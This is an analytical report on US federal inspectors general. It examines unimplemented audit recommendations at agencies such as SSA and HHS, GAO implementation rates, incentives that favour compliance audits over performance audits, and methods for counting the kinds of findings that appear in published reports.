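The number of recommendations that SSA itself showed as open fell from 183 in the previous year's report to 94 in 2026. SSA had closed 124 of the earlier 183 with the IG's agreement, while the IG's office had made another 111 recommendations. This progress doesn't show in the reports' totals, which are both 183, because the previous year's report listed only the recommendations that SSA still showed as open.

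Two months later, SSA OIG counted 137 unimplemented recommendations in its semiannual report for spring 2026, down from 265 a year earlier and the fewest in over eight years. This count is lower than January's 183 partly because it leaves out recent recommendations to give SSA time to act. The office also issued no information technology audits in those six months, so the backlog gained no new recommendations from such audits.

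In some of the 59 disputed closures, SSA closed a recommendation before making the change. One example comes from a 2024 audit of representative payees, the people SSA appoints to manage benefits for children and for adults who cannot manage their own. Some payees were missing from SSA's electronic system, so the auditors recommended better controls to ensure employees recorded them properly. SSA wrote a plan, scheduled it to begin in fiscal 2026 and closed the recommendation. The auditors liked the plan but noted that SSA had not yet carried it out. In the meantime, benefits might go directly to a child or to the wrong adult.

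Another disputed closure involves the auditors' recommendation that SSA regularly review all information technology investments after completion. SSA replied that it still considered its earlier response appropriate. According to the auditors, SSA will not know whether projects are achieving their purpose without these reviews. The recommendation concerns performance, and anyone relying on SSA's own records would think the agency had followed it.

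The IG may also be wrong about a closure. After problems with a debt management system, the auditors told SSA to revise its risk management policy so that software teams would identify risks and share them promptly. SSA instead added this requirement to its guidance for the teams. The auditors still count the recommendation as unimplemented, but they describe the harm from the old practice without explaining why the new guidance falls short. Settling the dispute would require checking whether the teams now manage risks better.

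### Why recommendations stay open

*Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open* (Paul 2026), a study for the nonprofit Program Integrity Alliance, gives several reasons, not all of which reflect badly on agencies. Agency leaders may change, or treat oversight as an obstacle. But an agency may lack the resources to do everything auditors ask, and some problems take years to fix. Auditors add to the backlog when they report findings too late or write vague recommendations that cover several problems at once. Reduced attention from Congress also contributes, because hearings and conditions on funding encourage agencies to act.

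Paul, a former assistant inspector general at the Department of Energy, also concludes that agencies disagree with auditors more often than their formal responses show. Agencies sometimes accept a recommendation on paper with no plan to implement it. Managers have a reason to do this, since rejecting a recommendation invites an argument with the IG, while accepting it creates no legal duty to carry it out. Congress would learn more from an honest refusal, because it could then ask who was right.

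The SSA figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. SSA had formally agreed with 59 of the 89 recommendations that it closed without satisfying the auditors, so its 30 formal disagreements are a poor guide to how many were in dispute. In the representative payee case, however, SSA did have a plan, and the disagreement was about whether a plan was enough.

An agency can agree to a recommendation long before acting on it. In November 2021 the National Labor Relations Board agreed, on the day its IG reported, to set up a quality review process for case data and a standard way of documenting the data. NLRB OIG's *Open Recommendations as of July 15 2026* (2026) lists both recommendations as still open more than four and a half years later. It isn't obvious why setting up a data check would take that long.

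In other cases the agency depends on someone else to act. After finding failures in how West Virginia responded to reports of child abuse, HHS-OIG recommended that the state retrain staff and change its software. The recommendations are listed under the federal Administration for Children and Families, but the state has to make the changes. An open recommendation may mean that the state is slow, that the federal agency isn't pressing it hard enough, or both.

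An agency may also leave a recommendation open because it thinks the auditors are wrong. HHS-OIG estimated that hospitals had reported $2.4 billion in unallowable charges for calling out trauma teams, but the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) did not agree to the recommendation to address them. The recommendation's open status doesn't show whether CMS is avoiding a mistake or leaving in place errors that may continue to affect what Medicare pays hospitals.

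Some delays are plainly failures. The Department of Education's IG told the House committee in 2013 that the department had missed the recommended six-month deadline for resolving 90 percent of the IG audits issued from January 2007 through 2010. In January 2013, 42 percent were still unresolved. The department lost the chance to recover $415 million because the statute of limitations ran out during its delays.

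### GAO's implementation rate

A more informative measure is the share of one year's recommendations that agencies have implemented after a fixed time, because new recommendations don't affect it. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* gives a rate of 77 percent after five years, compared with a target of 80 percent.

A year earlier the rate was 70 percent, but GAO measured it after four years instead of five. It added the fifth year because agencies were taking longer to deal with complex problems that often involved several of them. The two rates appear to describe the same recommendations, since fiscal 2020 was four years before fiscal 2024 and five years before fiscal 2025. Agencies seem to have implemented another 7 percent of them in the fifth year, but that doesn't show that agencies have become more responsive. The four-year rate fell from 77 percent in fiscal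 2020 to 70 percent in fiscal 2024.

Higher implementation rates often cover a longer period. Government Executive's *Agencies Actually Pay Attention to Most GAO Recommendations* (2015) reports that the consulting firm Deloitte analyzed more than 40,000 GAO recommendations from 26 years and found that agencies had implemented 81 percent. GAO reports that agencies have implemented about 84 percent of its more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010. Agencies have had much longer than five years to act on many of these, so the high rate does not necessarily mean that technical problems are easier to fix.

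Dividing HHS-OIG's 3,529 implemented recommendations by the total of implemented and unimplemented ones also gives a rate of 77 percent, which matches GAO's only by coincidence. Completed recommendations from as far back as fiscal 2017 stay in the HHS figure, so it can remain high even if the department implements few recent ones.

GAO's rate gives a minor change in guidance the same weight as a major repair. GAO separately names priority recommendations, which it thinks agency heads should deal with personally. In May 2025 it named three for SSA. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) records no completed action on them by June 2026. SSA's IG backlog fell sharply during much of the same period.

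NASA shows a similar pattern. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that the agency had implemented 72 percent of GAO's recommendations from five years earlier but had made no progress in the past year on three priority items, including an agency-wide cybersecurity risk assessment.

These cases show that an agency can have a respectable implementation rate, or a shrinking backlog, and still leave work undone that GAO considers urgent. They don't show that agencies usually avoid important recommendations, because GAO chooses its priorities from those still open, which excludes any important ones an agency has already completed. One year may also be too short to make a difficult change.

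### What closing a recommendation proves

Carrying out some recommendations directly produces a better result. SSA OIG found 42 people whose benefits SSA had withheld while choosing someone to manage the money, and recommended paying them about $185,000. If SSA pays them, they are better off, so closing the recommendation is good evidence of improvement.

Most recommendations are further from the result they are meant to produce. HHS-OIG recommended that CMS "consider requiring" independent medical laboratories to have emergency plans, so that patients could still get tested during an outbreak. In June 2026, HHS-OIG closed the recommendation as implemented. CMS could have met the wording by considering the idea and rejecting it. Even if CMS imposed a requirement, the laboratories would still have to write workable plans, and nobody would know how well the plans worked until an emergency or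 a realistic exercise.

The same gap can exist when the audit was about performance. HHS-OIG found that most children in Medicaid who needed follow-up care related to suicide did not receive it in time, and recommended that CMS help states with poor results. CMS could give that help and close the recommendation while children waited as long as before, perhaps because the states had too few clinicians.

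Auditors can get better evidence by measuring the problem again, which can reveal errors that a list of closed recommendations cannot. In January 2026, SSA OIG published a follow-up to an audit of people whose claims SSA had denied because they lacked the required insurance. It found 35 claimants who were entitled to retirement benefits. In another follow-up, on people entitled to more than one benefit, it told SSA to find out why employees were still making errors in complex calculations, and estimated that fixing the problem could put $112 million to better use.

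A follow-up audit that finds the same errors shows that the agency hasn't fixed them, but a follow-up can't show that the first audit caused an improvement.

### Closure targets

Officials who have to raise an implementation rate have a reason to start with the easiest recommendations, which could make the rate misleading. In an SSA audit of denied benefits for children, for example, the auditors recommended correcting 48 claims, worth about $121,000, and establishing controls to prevent similar errors. They estimated that the controls could put $92 million to better use. If SSA corrected only the claims, it would have implemented half the recommendations and captured about 0.1 percent of the estimated money.

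Correcting the claims first could still be sensible, since those children may need the money now. It becomes a problem if managers get most of the credit for doing so and lose interest in the controls.

GAO measures its own performance partly by whether agencies implement 80 percent of its recommendations. An audit office with such a target could also be tempted to reach it by recommending training courses and new guidance instead of difficult repairs. If it recommended eight training courses and two repairs to unsafe software, and the agency ran only the courses, the implementation rate would be 80 percent.

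Splitting recommendations has a similar effect. Paul finds that clear recommendations are easier to close than those covering several deficiencies, which is a good reason to give each deficiency its own recommendation. But an office that splits one problem into five recommendations can report five successes when the agency solves it, or four when the agency does everything except the hardest part.

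Auditors try to counter this by highlighting the recommendations they consider most important. GAO sent priority letters to the heads of 31 departments and agencies in fiscal 2025, and for the first time also wrote to some agencies' chief financial and information officers. HHS-OIG publishes a list of the unimplemented recommendations it thinks would do the most good. POGO reports that after the Defense Department's IG began publishing its unresolved recommendations, Pentagon leaders started meeting regularly with the IG's staff to discuss them.

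Weighting recommendations by their estimated savings would correct the score for the children's benefits but distort it elsewhere. SSA OIG lists three open recommendations from an August 2025 audit of how the agency administers its firewalls. The OIG withholds the details for security reasons and gives the potential savings of each as zero dollars, so all three would carry no weight in the score.

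## Interviews and surveys on the preference for compliance findings

Agencies can only implement the recommendations auditors make, and auditors can only recommend fixes for problems they looked for. IGs have wide discretion over what to look for, and critics say they too often choose compliance problems.

Much of the evidence for this criticism is testimony from IGs, their staff and the officials they audit. It helps explain why an office chooses one audit over another, which published reports seldom do. It is weaker evidence of how often IGs make the choices critics complain about, and many of the witnesses have a stake in the answer.

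### Light's three kinds of accountability

Light (1993), in *Monitoring Government*, made the argument that later critics have mostly built on. He interviewed former IGs and senior officials across the government, and studied the 1989 scandal at the Department of Housing and Urban Development that put IGs on the front pages. He distinguishes three ways to hold an agency to account:

- Compliance: write rules, look for people who break them, and correct or punish them.
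- Performance: set goals for results and reward the people who reach them.
- Capacity: give the agency the staff, systems and organization it needs to do its job.

Suppose a benefits office pays thousands of people the wrong amount. To improve compliance, auditors would find the incorrect payments so that managers could recover the money and discipline careless clerks. To improve performance, managers would set a target for accurate payments and reward the teams that met it. To improve capacity, the agency would replace the old software that requires clerks to copy figures by hand. The new software would cost the most and take the longest, but it might be the only measure that prevents the same errors next year.

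Light found that compliance monitoring dominated IGs' work, and he attributes this largely to politics. Members of Congress and presidents like findings that they can announce soon and act on cheaply, without a fight over what the program is for. They would rather hear that clerks broke a rule than that the agency needs 500 more clerks, because hiring them means asking for money and may not produce results until after the next election.

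People who worked with IGs can describe what Congress rewarded, so Light's interviews are reasonable evidence about incentives. The interviews can't establish what share of IGs' findings concerned compliance. The housing scandal is also an unusual case, which Light could study closely because something had gone badly wrong.

Moore and Gates published the first evaluation of the IG offices in 1986, under the title *Inspectors-General: Junkyard Dogs or Man's Best Friend?* They examined how politics and personalities affected the offices' impact, and how loosely people defined the ideas behind the IGs' mandate, such as waste and performance. Loose definitions give an IG another reason to prefer compliance findings. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a half-empty training course wastes money, but they will probably agree on whether the agency took the required three bids before hiring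 the trainer.

In the same year as Light's book, the National Performance Review, Vice President Al Gore's project to reform the federal government, reported complaints from federal employees that IGs' methods discouraged innovation. It recommended that IGs look beyond strict compliance and evaluate agencies' systems of management control.

### Why compliance audits are the easier choice

Another practical advantage of compliance audits, besides their ready-made criterion, is that the evidence is easier to collect. Auditors can check whether a grant program followed its procedures by pulling 200 files and looking for the required signatures. To learn whether the grants helped anyone, they may have to find the recipients a year later and estimate how they would have fared without the money.

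The difference in staff time affects how productive an office looks. Suppose an office has eight auditors free for a year, a compliance audit takes one auditor six months, and a study of whether a program works takes two auditors a full year. The office can complete 16 compliance audits or four program studies. If Congress judges it by the number of reports, the office looks four times as productive doing compliance audits, even if one program study would have been more useful than all 16 audits.

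IGs must report how many audits they complete. POGO's *Rating the Watchdogs* points out that a major, year-long study counts the same in this total as a simple compliance audit of a minor problem. An office could raise its total by splitting one audit in two.

Tyler and Jones (2018) wrote *The Watchdogs After Forty Years* for POGO, which had brought together its own staff and five former IGs to review the Inspector General Act. They say the Act's reporting requirements lead many IGs to spend significant time on "small-window" projects that improve their figures. They also say that IGs' offices often ignore a problem they can't put a dollar value on, turn against the whistleblower who reported it, or refer it to law enforcement so that they can count the referral.

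The former IGs in the group had run offices at Defense, Homeland Security, Interior and the Postal Service, among others, so they knew these temptations firsthand. But Tyler and Jones don't say how many offices behave this way or how often. POGO, which had been campaigning for changes to the Act for at least ten years, chose the group.

Tyler and Jones counted 22 reporting requirements for IGs. The Defense Department IG's two reports to Congress in 2017 each ran to more than 150 pages, mostly summaries of individual audits. Tyler and Jones propose that Congress shorten the list of requirements and ask for more about effects on public health, safety and constitutional rights. This would help an IG whose recommendation makes a hospital safer but costs money in the short term. It would also make the reports harder to verify, since anyone can check a number but an IG can easily write a flattering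 account of the office's influence on public health.

Congress also affects the choice through what it asks of IGs. *Walking the Line* (2016), by the Partnership for Public Service and the consulting firm Grant Thornton, found that members of Congress often urge IGs to look into particular mistakes or wrongdoing, but seldom press them to prevent problems or to identify practices that other agencies could copy. The report draws on interviews with 21 IGs, including those of all 15 Cabinet departments, and with agency executives, former IGs and congressional staff.

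The skills of an office's staff also limit what it can examine. Accountants and criminal investigators are well prepared to find a false invoice, but they may need help to judge whether a treatment works or a computer system is safe. When David Williams was IG of the Postal Service, he hired researchers as well as auditors and investigators. They studied the risks that technology posed to paper mail, and Williams proposed selling advertising space on postal trucks to make up for lost revenue, an idea unlikely to come from a financial audit.

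Most offices would have to build this kind of expertise. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that published a critique of federal oversight in 2026, notes that some IGs have no separate unit for evaluations and inspections. Those units that do exist are generally smaller than the audit units. An IG who wants more performance findings may therefore have to hire people with other skills before changing what the office examines. Until then, an office staffed mainly by auditors will tend to keep producing audits.

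### Work that Congress requires

IGs can reply that Congress asked for much of this work. *Balancing Independence and Positive Engagement* (Johnson, Newcomer and Allison 2015), a study of six IG offices, lists the duties that Congress has added since 1990. IGs must oversee audits of their agencies' financial statements, help determine whether financial systems comply with federal law, and evaluate information security every year. In 2015 new requirements covered conference spending, purchase and travel cards, and improper payments.

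AGA, an association of government financial professionals, surveyed IGs in 2015 about the burden of mandatory audits. The Partnership for Public Service reports that 52 percent of them devoted at least a fifth of their audit resources to these audits. Among smaller offices, the share was more than a quarter. Arthur Elkins, then IG of the Environmental Protection Agency, said these duties took resources from the discretionary work where IGs add the most value.

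Mandates are only part of the explanation, however. In nearly half of the offices surveyed, required work took up less than a fifth of audit resources, and the office could choose how to use the rest. The mandatory share may have been far above a fifth in some of the other offices.

IGs don't regard all compliance work as a burden, either. According to AGA (2015), they generally thought agencies' annual financial statement audits should not be cut back. Half said they would use extra money for audits related to information security. In a GAO survey published in 1999, IGs also expected reviews of information technology to grow more than any other kind of work. They were generally satisfied with their role and the law behind it.

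These answers suggest that IGs want to examine technical subjects, but they don't show that the resulting audits would produce technical findings. For example, an information security auditor can check whether a system's authorization is current or try to break into the system. An auditor who checks the authorization and finds it expired has a compliance finding but still doesn't know whether an intruder could get in.

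Such a finding can still be a useful warning. In 2014 the IG of the Office of Personnel Management reported that more than half of the agency's 21 information technology systems had outdated security assessments and authorizations. Hackers stole personal data on more than 21 million people in a breach that became public the following year. Neglected paperwork may be a sign that nobody is looking after the system. But readers can't tell from the number of outdated assessments whether the auditors had found the weakness that the hackers used.

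### Fear of the inspector general

Some critics go further and claim that an emphasis on compliance makes agencies worse. In *Walking the Line*, the Partnership reports that agency leaders and employees often hesitate to test new ideas because they fear the IG will draw attention to their failures. One former agency leader suggested that managers say in advance when they are trying a new approach that may fail. An IG could then judge whether they ran the trial sensibly, without treating a disappointing result as mismanagement.

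The declaration would need limits. A manager could call any badly planned project an experiment, and the public may not want officials to experiment with some things, such as the rules for storing dangerous chemicals. Auditors would at least have to know what the manager hoped to achieve, how much money was at stake and when the trial would stop.

Another complaint is that compliance takes time away from the work itself. An opinion article in ICT's *Rethinking Government Oversight* argues that program managers must answer many reporting requests, often without extra money, while still being responsible for their programs' success. The article draws on the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Oversight Matters*, in which a task force that included former senior officials called for a better balance between compliance and mission. The task force also said compliance was important to the success of any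 mission.

The Niskanen Center retells a case from the task force's work. A man with a broken foot drove himself to a veterans' hospital, stopped ten feet from the door and called the main line for help getting inside. The employee who answered followed hospital policy and told him to call 911 and pay for transport.

An auditor who used that policy as the criterion would find nothing wrong, while one who asked whether injured veterans could get into the hospital would find an obvious failure and trace it to the policy. Niskanen therefore wants auditors who discover a broken rule to ask how binding the rule is and whether the rule is the problem. In this case, an employee who broke the policy and fetched a wheelchair might have served the patient better.

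Niskanen acknowledges that other rules prevent deaths, as in mental health screening for veterans, where skipping a step could be disastrous. It proposes that IGs and agencies agree in advance on which programs must follow procedure strictly and which can tolerate more discretion. This is sensible, but the agreement would be hardest to reach for new programs, whose managers most need discretion because they know the least about what could go wrong.

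Oversight can also encourage new ideas. Metzenbaum, in a chapter on federal oversight, argues that it can expose poor work and keep programs from continuing out of habit. Overseers can also find similar organizations that do better, which pressures an agency much as competitors pressure a business.

Robert Westbrooks did this as IG of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which insures private pensions. The corporation was required to have a risk management officer but had none. Westbrooks looked into the cause instead of reporting the breach and recommending an appointment, and learned that officials hesitated because they lacked good examples of such officers elsewhere. He wrote a paper describing how the Departments of Education and the Treasury, the Small Business Administration and California's public pension fund handled the job. Within two weeks the corporation had appointed an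 acting chief risk officer.

Westbrooks started from a broken rule but went on to remove an obstacle, so in Light's terms he built capacity. However, the story comes from the IG himself, and an appointment is an output, which doesn't show that the corporation managed its risks any better.

The claim that IGs make officials timid has a similar weakness, because nobody can count the ideas that officials never tried. A manager who says that the IG stopped him from innovating may be right, or he may have lacked a good idea and found the IG a convenient excuse. Interviews can't separate these explanations, so the claim needs a causal test, such as an experiment.

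### Keeping out of policy

IGs have a principled reason to avoid some questions about performance. If an IG helps choose a policy, people may doubt the IG's later judgment of how well it worked. Peggy Gustafson, then IG of the Small Business Administration, told the Partnership's interviewers that she stayed out of program policy so that everyone would understand her independent role.

Most of the IGs whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed also kept their distance from their agency's leaders. Four of the six did not attend leadership meetings, and the two who did stayed out of policy discussions. One IG described the difficulty of finding the right distance, since an IG who stays too aloof may miss information or become irrelevant, while one who gets close to the leaders may appear to work for them.

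An IG can audit a program's performance and stay neutral on policy. It can ask whether a job training program gets people into work without deciding whether the government should pay for job training, because Congress has already set that goal. Staying neutral is harder if the auditors conclude that the program fails because of its design. Suppose Congress requires short courses and the auditors find that only long ones lead to jobs. Reporting this is useful, but the program's supporters and opponents will both read it as a judgment on the policy. It is much safer for the IG to report that the program lost its attendance records.

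IGs may also get too little help choosing better topics. All six offices asked agency leaders to suggest topics for audits and evaluations, but the leaders typically offered none. Managers who complain that audits miss what matters to their programs could partly address the problem by suggesting topics.

### What the people involved can report

The six-office study found that relations between IGs and agencies varied, even under much the same law. In the summer of 2014, Johnson and colleagues interviewed the six IGs, 21 of their staff, seven agency leaders and two congressional staff members. Relations were good at four agencies, where leaders said the IG's office produced useful findings that strengthened the agency. Relations were strained at the other two. A leader at one said that "IG is a dirty word everywhere in the agency," and the agency's lawyer at the other regularly challenged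 the IG's authority.

The leaders' praise has some value as evidence because it comes from the people IGs audit. But only seven leaders took part, and IGs had to agree to the study before the researchers approached anyone else in their agencies. Four of the ten IGs they asked did not take part. Those four may have had worse relations with their agencies, or they may have been busy. Johnson and colleagues state that their sample doesn't represent all IGs.

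They also promised participants anonymity, which probably made them more candid but prevents readers from checking their accounts against the public record. If readers knew which two agencies had strained relations, they could look up whether those agencies had also implemented fewer recommendations or had just been through a scandal. *Book Review* (2020), an academic journal's review of Johnson and Newcomer's later book, argues that the unnamed offices may be too different to compare.

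Johnson and Newcomer followed the case studies with a survey in the fall of 2016. They sent it to at least five officials in each of the 73 IG offices at the time, or at least 365 people, and received 59 replies. They analyzed only the replies from IGs themselves, so that each office counts once. These came from 26 of the 73 IGs.

Their main conclusion is that an IG's work depends heavily on context. Congress gave the offices much the same mission and powers, but each IG adapts to the agency's programs, leaders and oversight committees. This is a reason to be cautious about any general claim that IGs prefer compliance. An office that oversees hospitals and one that oversees a grant program may make quite different choices, and an average of 26 offices can hide such differences.

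Even a perfect survey of IGs would provide no evidence on the detection rate, because IGs cannot report weaknesses that their auditors missed. IGs may also be mistaken about why their work succeeds. In an earlier survey by Newcomer and George Grob (2004), the most common answer, at 49 percent, was that good communication with managers was important to getting recommendations implemented. Communication may well help, but it is also easier to get along with managers who already agree with the recommendations.

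An inspector general's office can learn more by checking its past work than by asking its staff. John Roth, as IG of the Department of Homeland Security, had his office review old audit reports to see which recommendations the department had followed and whether they had made any difference. IGs could use the results to decide which kinds of audit to repeat, though they would still have to estimate what the department would have done anyway.

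The testimony also doesn't show how strong the preference for compliance is. Federal News Network introduced *Walking the Line*, a study by the Partnership and Grant Thornton, with the claim that IGs might focus too much on narrow compliance issues. The study's interviews support the more limited conclusion that required work and the pressure to produce numbers draw IGs away from more useful audits. Estimating the balance between compliance and performance findings requires counting them in published reports.

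### Proposals from 2026

The criticism has changed little since 1993, but the proposals have become more specific. The Niskanen Center wants IGs to conduct more evaluations, which it considers better suited than audits to assessing whether programs work. It supports this by comparing a few report titles, which is weak evidence about thousands of reports. It accepts that traditional audits are essential and often the right tool where money is involved.

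Niskanen also argues that auditors too often respond to a failure by recommending another procedure, and that agencies then describe their changes in writing until the auditors are satisfied. It would have agencies show that the changes work instead. For example, the IG at Veterans Affairs found that 27 percent of callers to a hotline for homeless veterans in fiscal 2013 had reached an answering machine. The department replaced the machine and rearranged staff schedules. It could demonstrate progress by showing how many callers now reach a counselor on the first try.

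Niskanen also wants IGs to get involved earlier. In March 2026, auditors at Health and Human Services reported that a Medicare contractor had received over $4 million in overpayments in 2018 and 2019. The contractor disagreed with the recommendation to repay the money, and Niskanen doubts that taxpayers will ever see it. The Justice Department's IG has begun to monitor the Bureau of Prisons' use of a new $5 billion allocation while the bureau is still planning and spending it. Early advice could prevent losses, but it also raises the problem of neutrality again.

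In *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General*, Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) argue that IGs should pay more attention to outcomes, especially for people who depend most on public services. Lang is the inspector general of New York State. The three write that people have mostly measured IGs by arrests, indictments, savings and money recovered, so IGs have concentrated on what goes wrong in government.

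One of their examples also supports defending traditional IG work on the grounds that fraud can itself be a failure of performance. Black babies in Wisconsin were three times as likely to die as white babies. The state paid for a Medicaid benefit that coordinated care and nutrition services for mothers at high risk. The state health department's IG found extensive fraud, including providers who used stolen identities to bill for services they never delivered. Some mothers therefore missed help the state had paid for. The IG made eight criminal referrals, and the state removed fraudulent providers and directed mothers to others who could help.

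Catching these providers was ordinary fraud work, but it directly served the program's purpose. We don't know whether it saved any babies, and a count of referrals would make the work look successful either way. Black infant mortality in the state averaged 12.9 deaths per 1,000 births from 2020 to 2022 and 12.7 from 2022 to 2024. Much of the crackdown may have come too late to affect those figures, and infant deaths have many causes besides missing services.

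Eichenthal and colleagues also want IGs to report when programs work, because closing a good program wastes money just as funding a bad one does. They complain that CIGIE's annual report for fiscal 2023 highlights questioned costs, prosecutions and other responses to problems, and that CIGIE gives no award for identifying a successful program.

Their model audit is a 2023 review by Chicago's IG of the city's work with people living in homeless encampments. Critics had accused the city of neglecting the encampments and of clearing them improperly. The auditors read program records, interviewed staff, residents and homeless people, and visited encampments with and without notice. They found that the city made reasonable efforts to protect people's portable belongings, and that its rehousing events largely ensured that participants got and kept housing. The audit covered both compliance and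 performance, and the IG published it even though the findings were mostly favorable.

A favorable finding is credible only if the IG could have safely published an unfavorable one. Eichenthal and colleagues therefore propose giving IGs fixed terms and allowing their removal only for cause. They cite the IG of the U.S. Agency for International Development, who reported in 2025 on the damage from a funding freeze and mass firings there. The President dismissed him soon afterward, which they describe as retaliation. Other IGs could reasonably conclude that reporting a compliance failure, such as a missing signature, is safer than reporting the effects of a president's policy.

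## Counts of compliance and performance findings in published reports

No good government-wide count of compliance and performance findings exists. CIGIE doesn't even separate audits from evaluations. Its fiscal 2025 annual report gives one figure, 1,999, for all the audit, inspection and evaluation reports that IGs issued. Other people have counted topics, spending and staff, and those counts answer parts of the question.

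### The topics of 39,259 reports

*Unelected Oversight* (Drolc 2020), a doctoral dissertation, collected 39,259 reports that 49 IG offices had posted online, dating from 1994 to 2018. Earlier researchers had mostly counted IGs' activities or added up their claimed savings, often from the semiannual reports to Congress. Those semiannual reports are a poor source for counting compliance and performance findings. *Inspector general reports as instruments of governmental accountability* (Freides 1992) argued that they don't adequately convey the quality of an agency's administration.

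Drolc used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words into topics when they tend to appear in the same documents, as "grantee", "invoice" and "reimbursement" might. The method also estimates how much of each report belongs to each topic. The model produced 130 topics, of which Drolc discarded three as meaningless and sorted the other 127 into 21 major issues. Three of these issues made up around 60 percent of all the words: auditing and financial management, budget and spending, and performance management and accountability.

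Although one of the three largest categories is about performance, this isn't necessarily a good result for IGs. The other two are about money, and a report's topic is different from its finding. A topic model would probably group the two audits of the hypothetical hospital together because both would be full of words like "appointment", "clinic" and "wait", even though one found that clerks broke a data-entry rule and the other found that patients waited 60 days. An audit could also fall under performance management because managers had filed their performance reports late, which is a compliance finding.

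A topic model is better suited to Drolc's own question, which was how widely IGs spread their attention. Drolc measured this with the Blau index:

diversity = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of an office's words in a year that belong to topic i. An office that writes about one topic scores 0, and one that divides its words equally among n topics scores 1 − 1/n. The average score was 0.914, about what an office would get by dividing its words equally among 12 topics. IGs evidently write about many subjects, but the score doesn't distinguish compliance work from performance work, so an office that checked the paperwork of 12 programs could score the same as one that measured their results.

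The dissertation can't give a share for fraud either, because IGs don't publish separate reports on some of the investigations that end in prosecution. CIGIE counts 15,916 closed investigations in fiscal 2025, about eight times the number of audit and evaluation reports. That ratio overstates the share of effort IGs put into investigations, since an investigation may concern one employee while an audit may cover a whole program.

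Spending is a better guide to effort, but the figures are old. For GAO's *Inspectors General* (1999), 56 of 57 IGs reported how they had divided their money in fiscal 1997, but GAO did not verify their answers. The presidentially appointed IGs, who accounted for 95 percent of the total, spent 31 percent of their money on investigations, 29 percent on performance audits, 17 percent on financial audits and 4 percent on inspections. Performance audits and inspections together took 33 percent, so these IGs spent at most roughly a third of their money on finding out whether programs worked. The true share was probably lower, because a performance audit can consist entirely of compliance work.

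### The mandated share of audit work

Some of IGs' audit work is mandatory. Besides the yearly reviews of financial statements and information security, most IGs must check each year whether their agency followed the law on improper payments, which are payments the government should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount.

In the 2015 AGA survey, about half of the offices put at least a fifth of their audit resources into this work. Figures for individual offices are hard to find, but GAO's older survey allows another rough estimate. Presidentially appointed IGs spent 46 percent of their money on audits, including 17 percent on financial audits, so financial audits made up about 37 percent of audit spending. That estimate is too high for 1997 because some of the financial audits were voluntary, but Congress has since added yearly reviews of information security and improper payments.

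Small offices have particular trouble with the newer reviews, according to AGA (2013), which interviewed IGs and their senior staff. The reviews need specialists, and a small office may have to hire a contractor or borrow someone from another IG. If the required reviews occupy three auditors, they take up 30 percent of an office of 10 but only 5 percent of an office of 60. The real difference is smaller because a large agency has more accounts and computer systems to review.

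Cutting staff also raises the share of auditors doing required work. If 25 of an office's 100 auditors do required work, losing 19 of the others raises that share from 25 to 31 percent. The IG can protect the required reviews only by dropping discretionary audits, which may include most of the performance audits. The proportion of compliance findings could then rise even though the IG's preferences had not changed.

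A simple count of reports can understate how much time this work takes. If each of the 70 IGs issued one report a year for each of the three duties, the total would be 210, or about a tenth of the 1,999 reports. The actual number could be lower because some agencies don't have all three duties, or higher because some departments need several financial audits. A tenth of the reports could easily take a fifth or more of the auditors' time.

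Mandated reviews also make it harder to infer what IGs prefer. Drolc removed 489 reports that members of Congress had requested, because they could distort a measure of how IGs set their own agendas. IGs don't choose the financial audits that the law requires either.

Required work can still lead to performance findings. The officials AGA interviewed said reviewing an agency's controls during the financial audit gave them opportunities for performance audits in related areas. For example, an auditor checking a hospital's accounts might notice that it pays rent on a clinic that has no patients. AGA did not choose the offices at random, and it conducted the interviews jointly with Kearney & Company, an accounting firm that sells audits to federal agencies.

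### Audits and evaluations

The Niskanen Center argues that audits lean toward compliance and evaluations toward results. Its evidence is the titles of four reports that the IG at Health and Human Services published in 2025. The two audits concerned missing cybersecurity language in contracts and the Indian Health Service's controls over building sanitation facilities. The two evaluations found that most children in Medicaid did not get timely follow-up care related to suicide, and that fewer than one in five Medicare enrollees with opioid use disorder received medication for it.

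Niskanen chose these strikingly different titles to illustrate its argument, and titles can mislead. The sanitation audit may have found that families went without clean water because projects ran late, which would be a performance finding under a title about controls. Likewise, a title about late care could belong to a report mainly about whether clinics met a legal deadline.

Niskanen's claim that evaluation units are generally smaller than audit units is better supported. In fiscal 1997, presidentially appointed IGs spent about 11 times as much on audits as on inspections, although GAO counted some program evaluations as performance audits. Across all offices in GAO's survey, 45 percent of the 9,348 staff were auditors and 2 percent were computer specialists.

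In 2003 HHS-OIG had the largest evaluation unit of any IG, with 136 people and a budget of more than $13 million a year. The unit was nearly three times the size of the next largest. The units at Amtrak and the Small Business Administration had only three to five people. A current comparison would need new data, since the latest survey of evaluation units listed on CIGIE's *Inspection & Evaluation Committee* page dates from 2010.

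Because audits are so much more common, they could produce most of the performance findings even if Niskanen is right about evaluations. Suppose an office completes 110 audits and 10 evaluations, and 30 percent of the audits and 80 percent of the evaluations reach a performance finding. The audits would produce 33 such findings and the evaluations 8. Doubling the number of evaluations would add another 8, while raising the share of audits that reach a performance finding from 30 to 40 percent would add 11.

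### One report under two coding rules

Counting findings requires a rule for classifying them, and reasonable rules can produce opposite results. In August 2025 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), identified about $55.6 million in possibly fraudulent refund checks. According to CIGIE's summary, IRS employees had not followed the procedures for confirming people's identities, which allowed people to file fraudulent payroll tax forms and obtain refunds. The IG recommended alerting employees to the scheme and requiring them to complete the identity checks. IRS managers agreed and provided more training.

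Two coders could read the summary of this IRS audit correctly and still classify its finding differently. A coder who classifies findings by their criterion would call it a compliance finding, because the auditors compared what employees did with the procedure they were supposed to follow. A coder who classifies findings by their effect would call it a performance finding, because the IRS is supposed to pay refunds to the people it owes and may have sent $55.6 million to thieves.

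The type of review wouldn't settle the matter either. The report's number suggests it came from the tax IG's inspections and evaluations unit, which should lean toward results if Niskanen is right.

The choice of coding rule can reverse a study's result. In a hypothetical set of 100 reports with one finding each, 30 findings describe a broken rule and no effect on the program's results, 20 describe poor results and no broken rule, and 50 describe both. Coding by criterion classifies 80 percent of the findings as compliance findings, while coding by effect classifies 70 percent as performance findings. A critic and a defender of IGs could therefore publish honest counts that appear to contradict each other.

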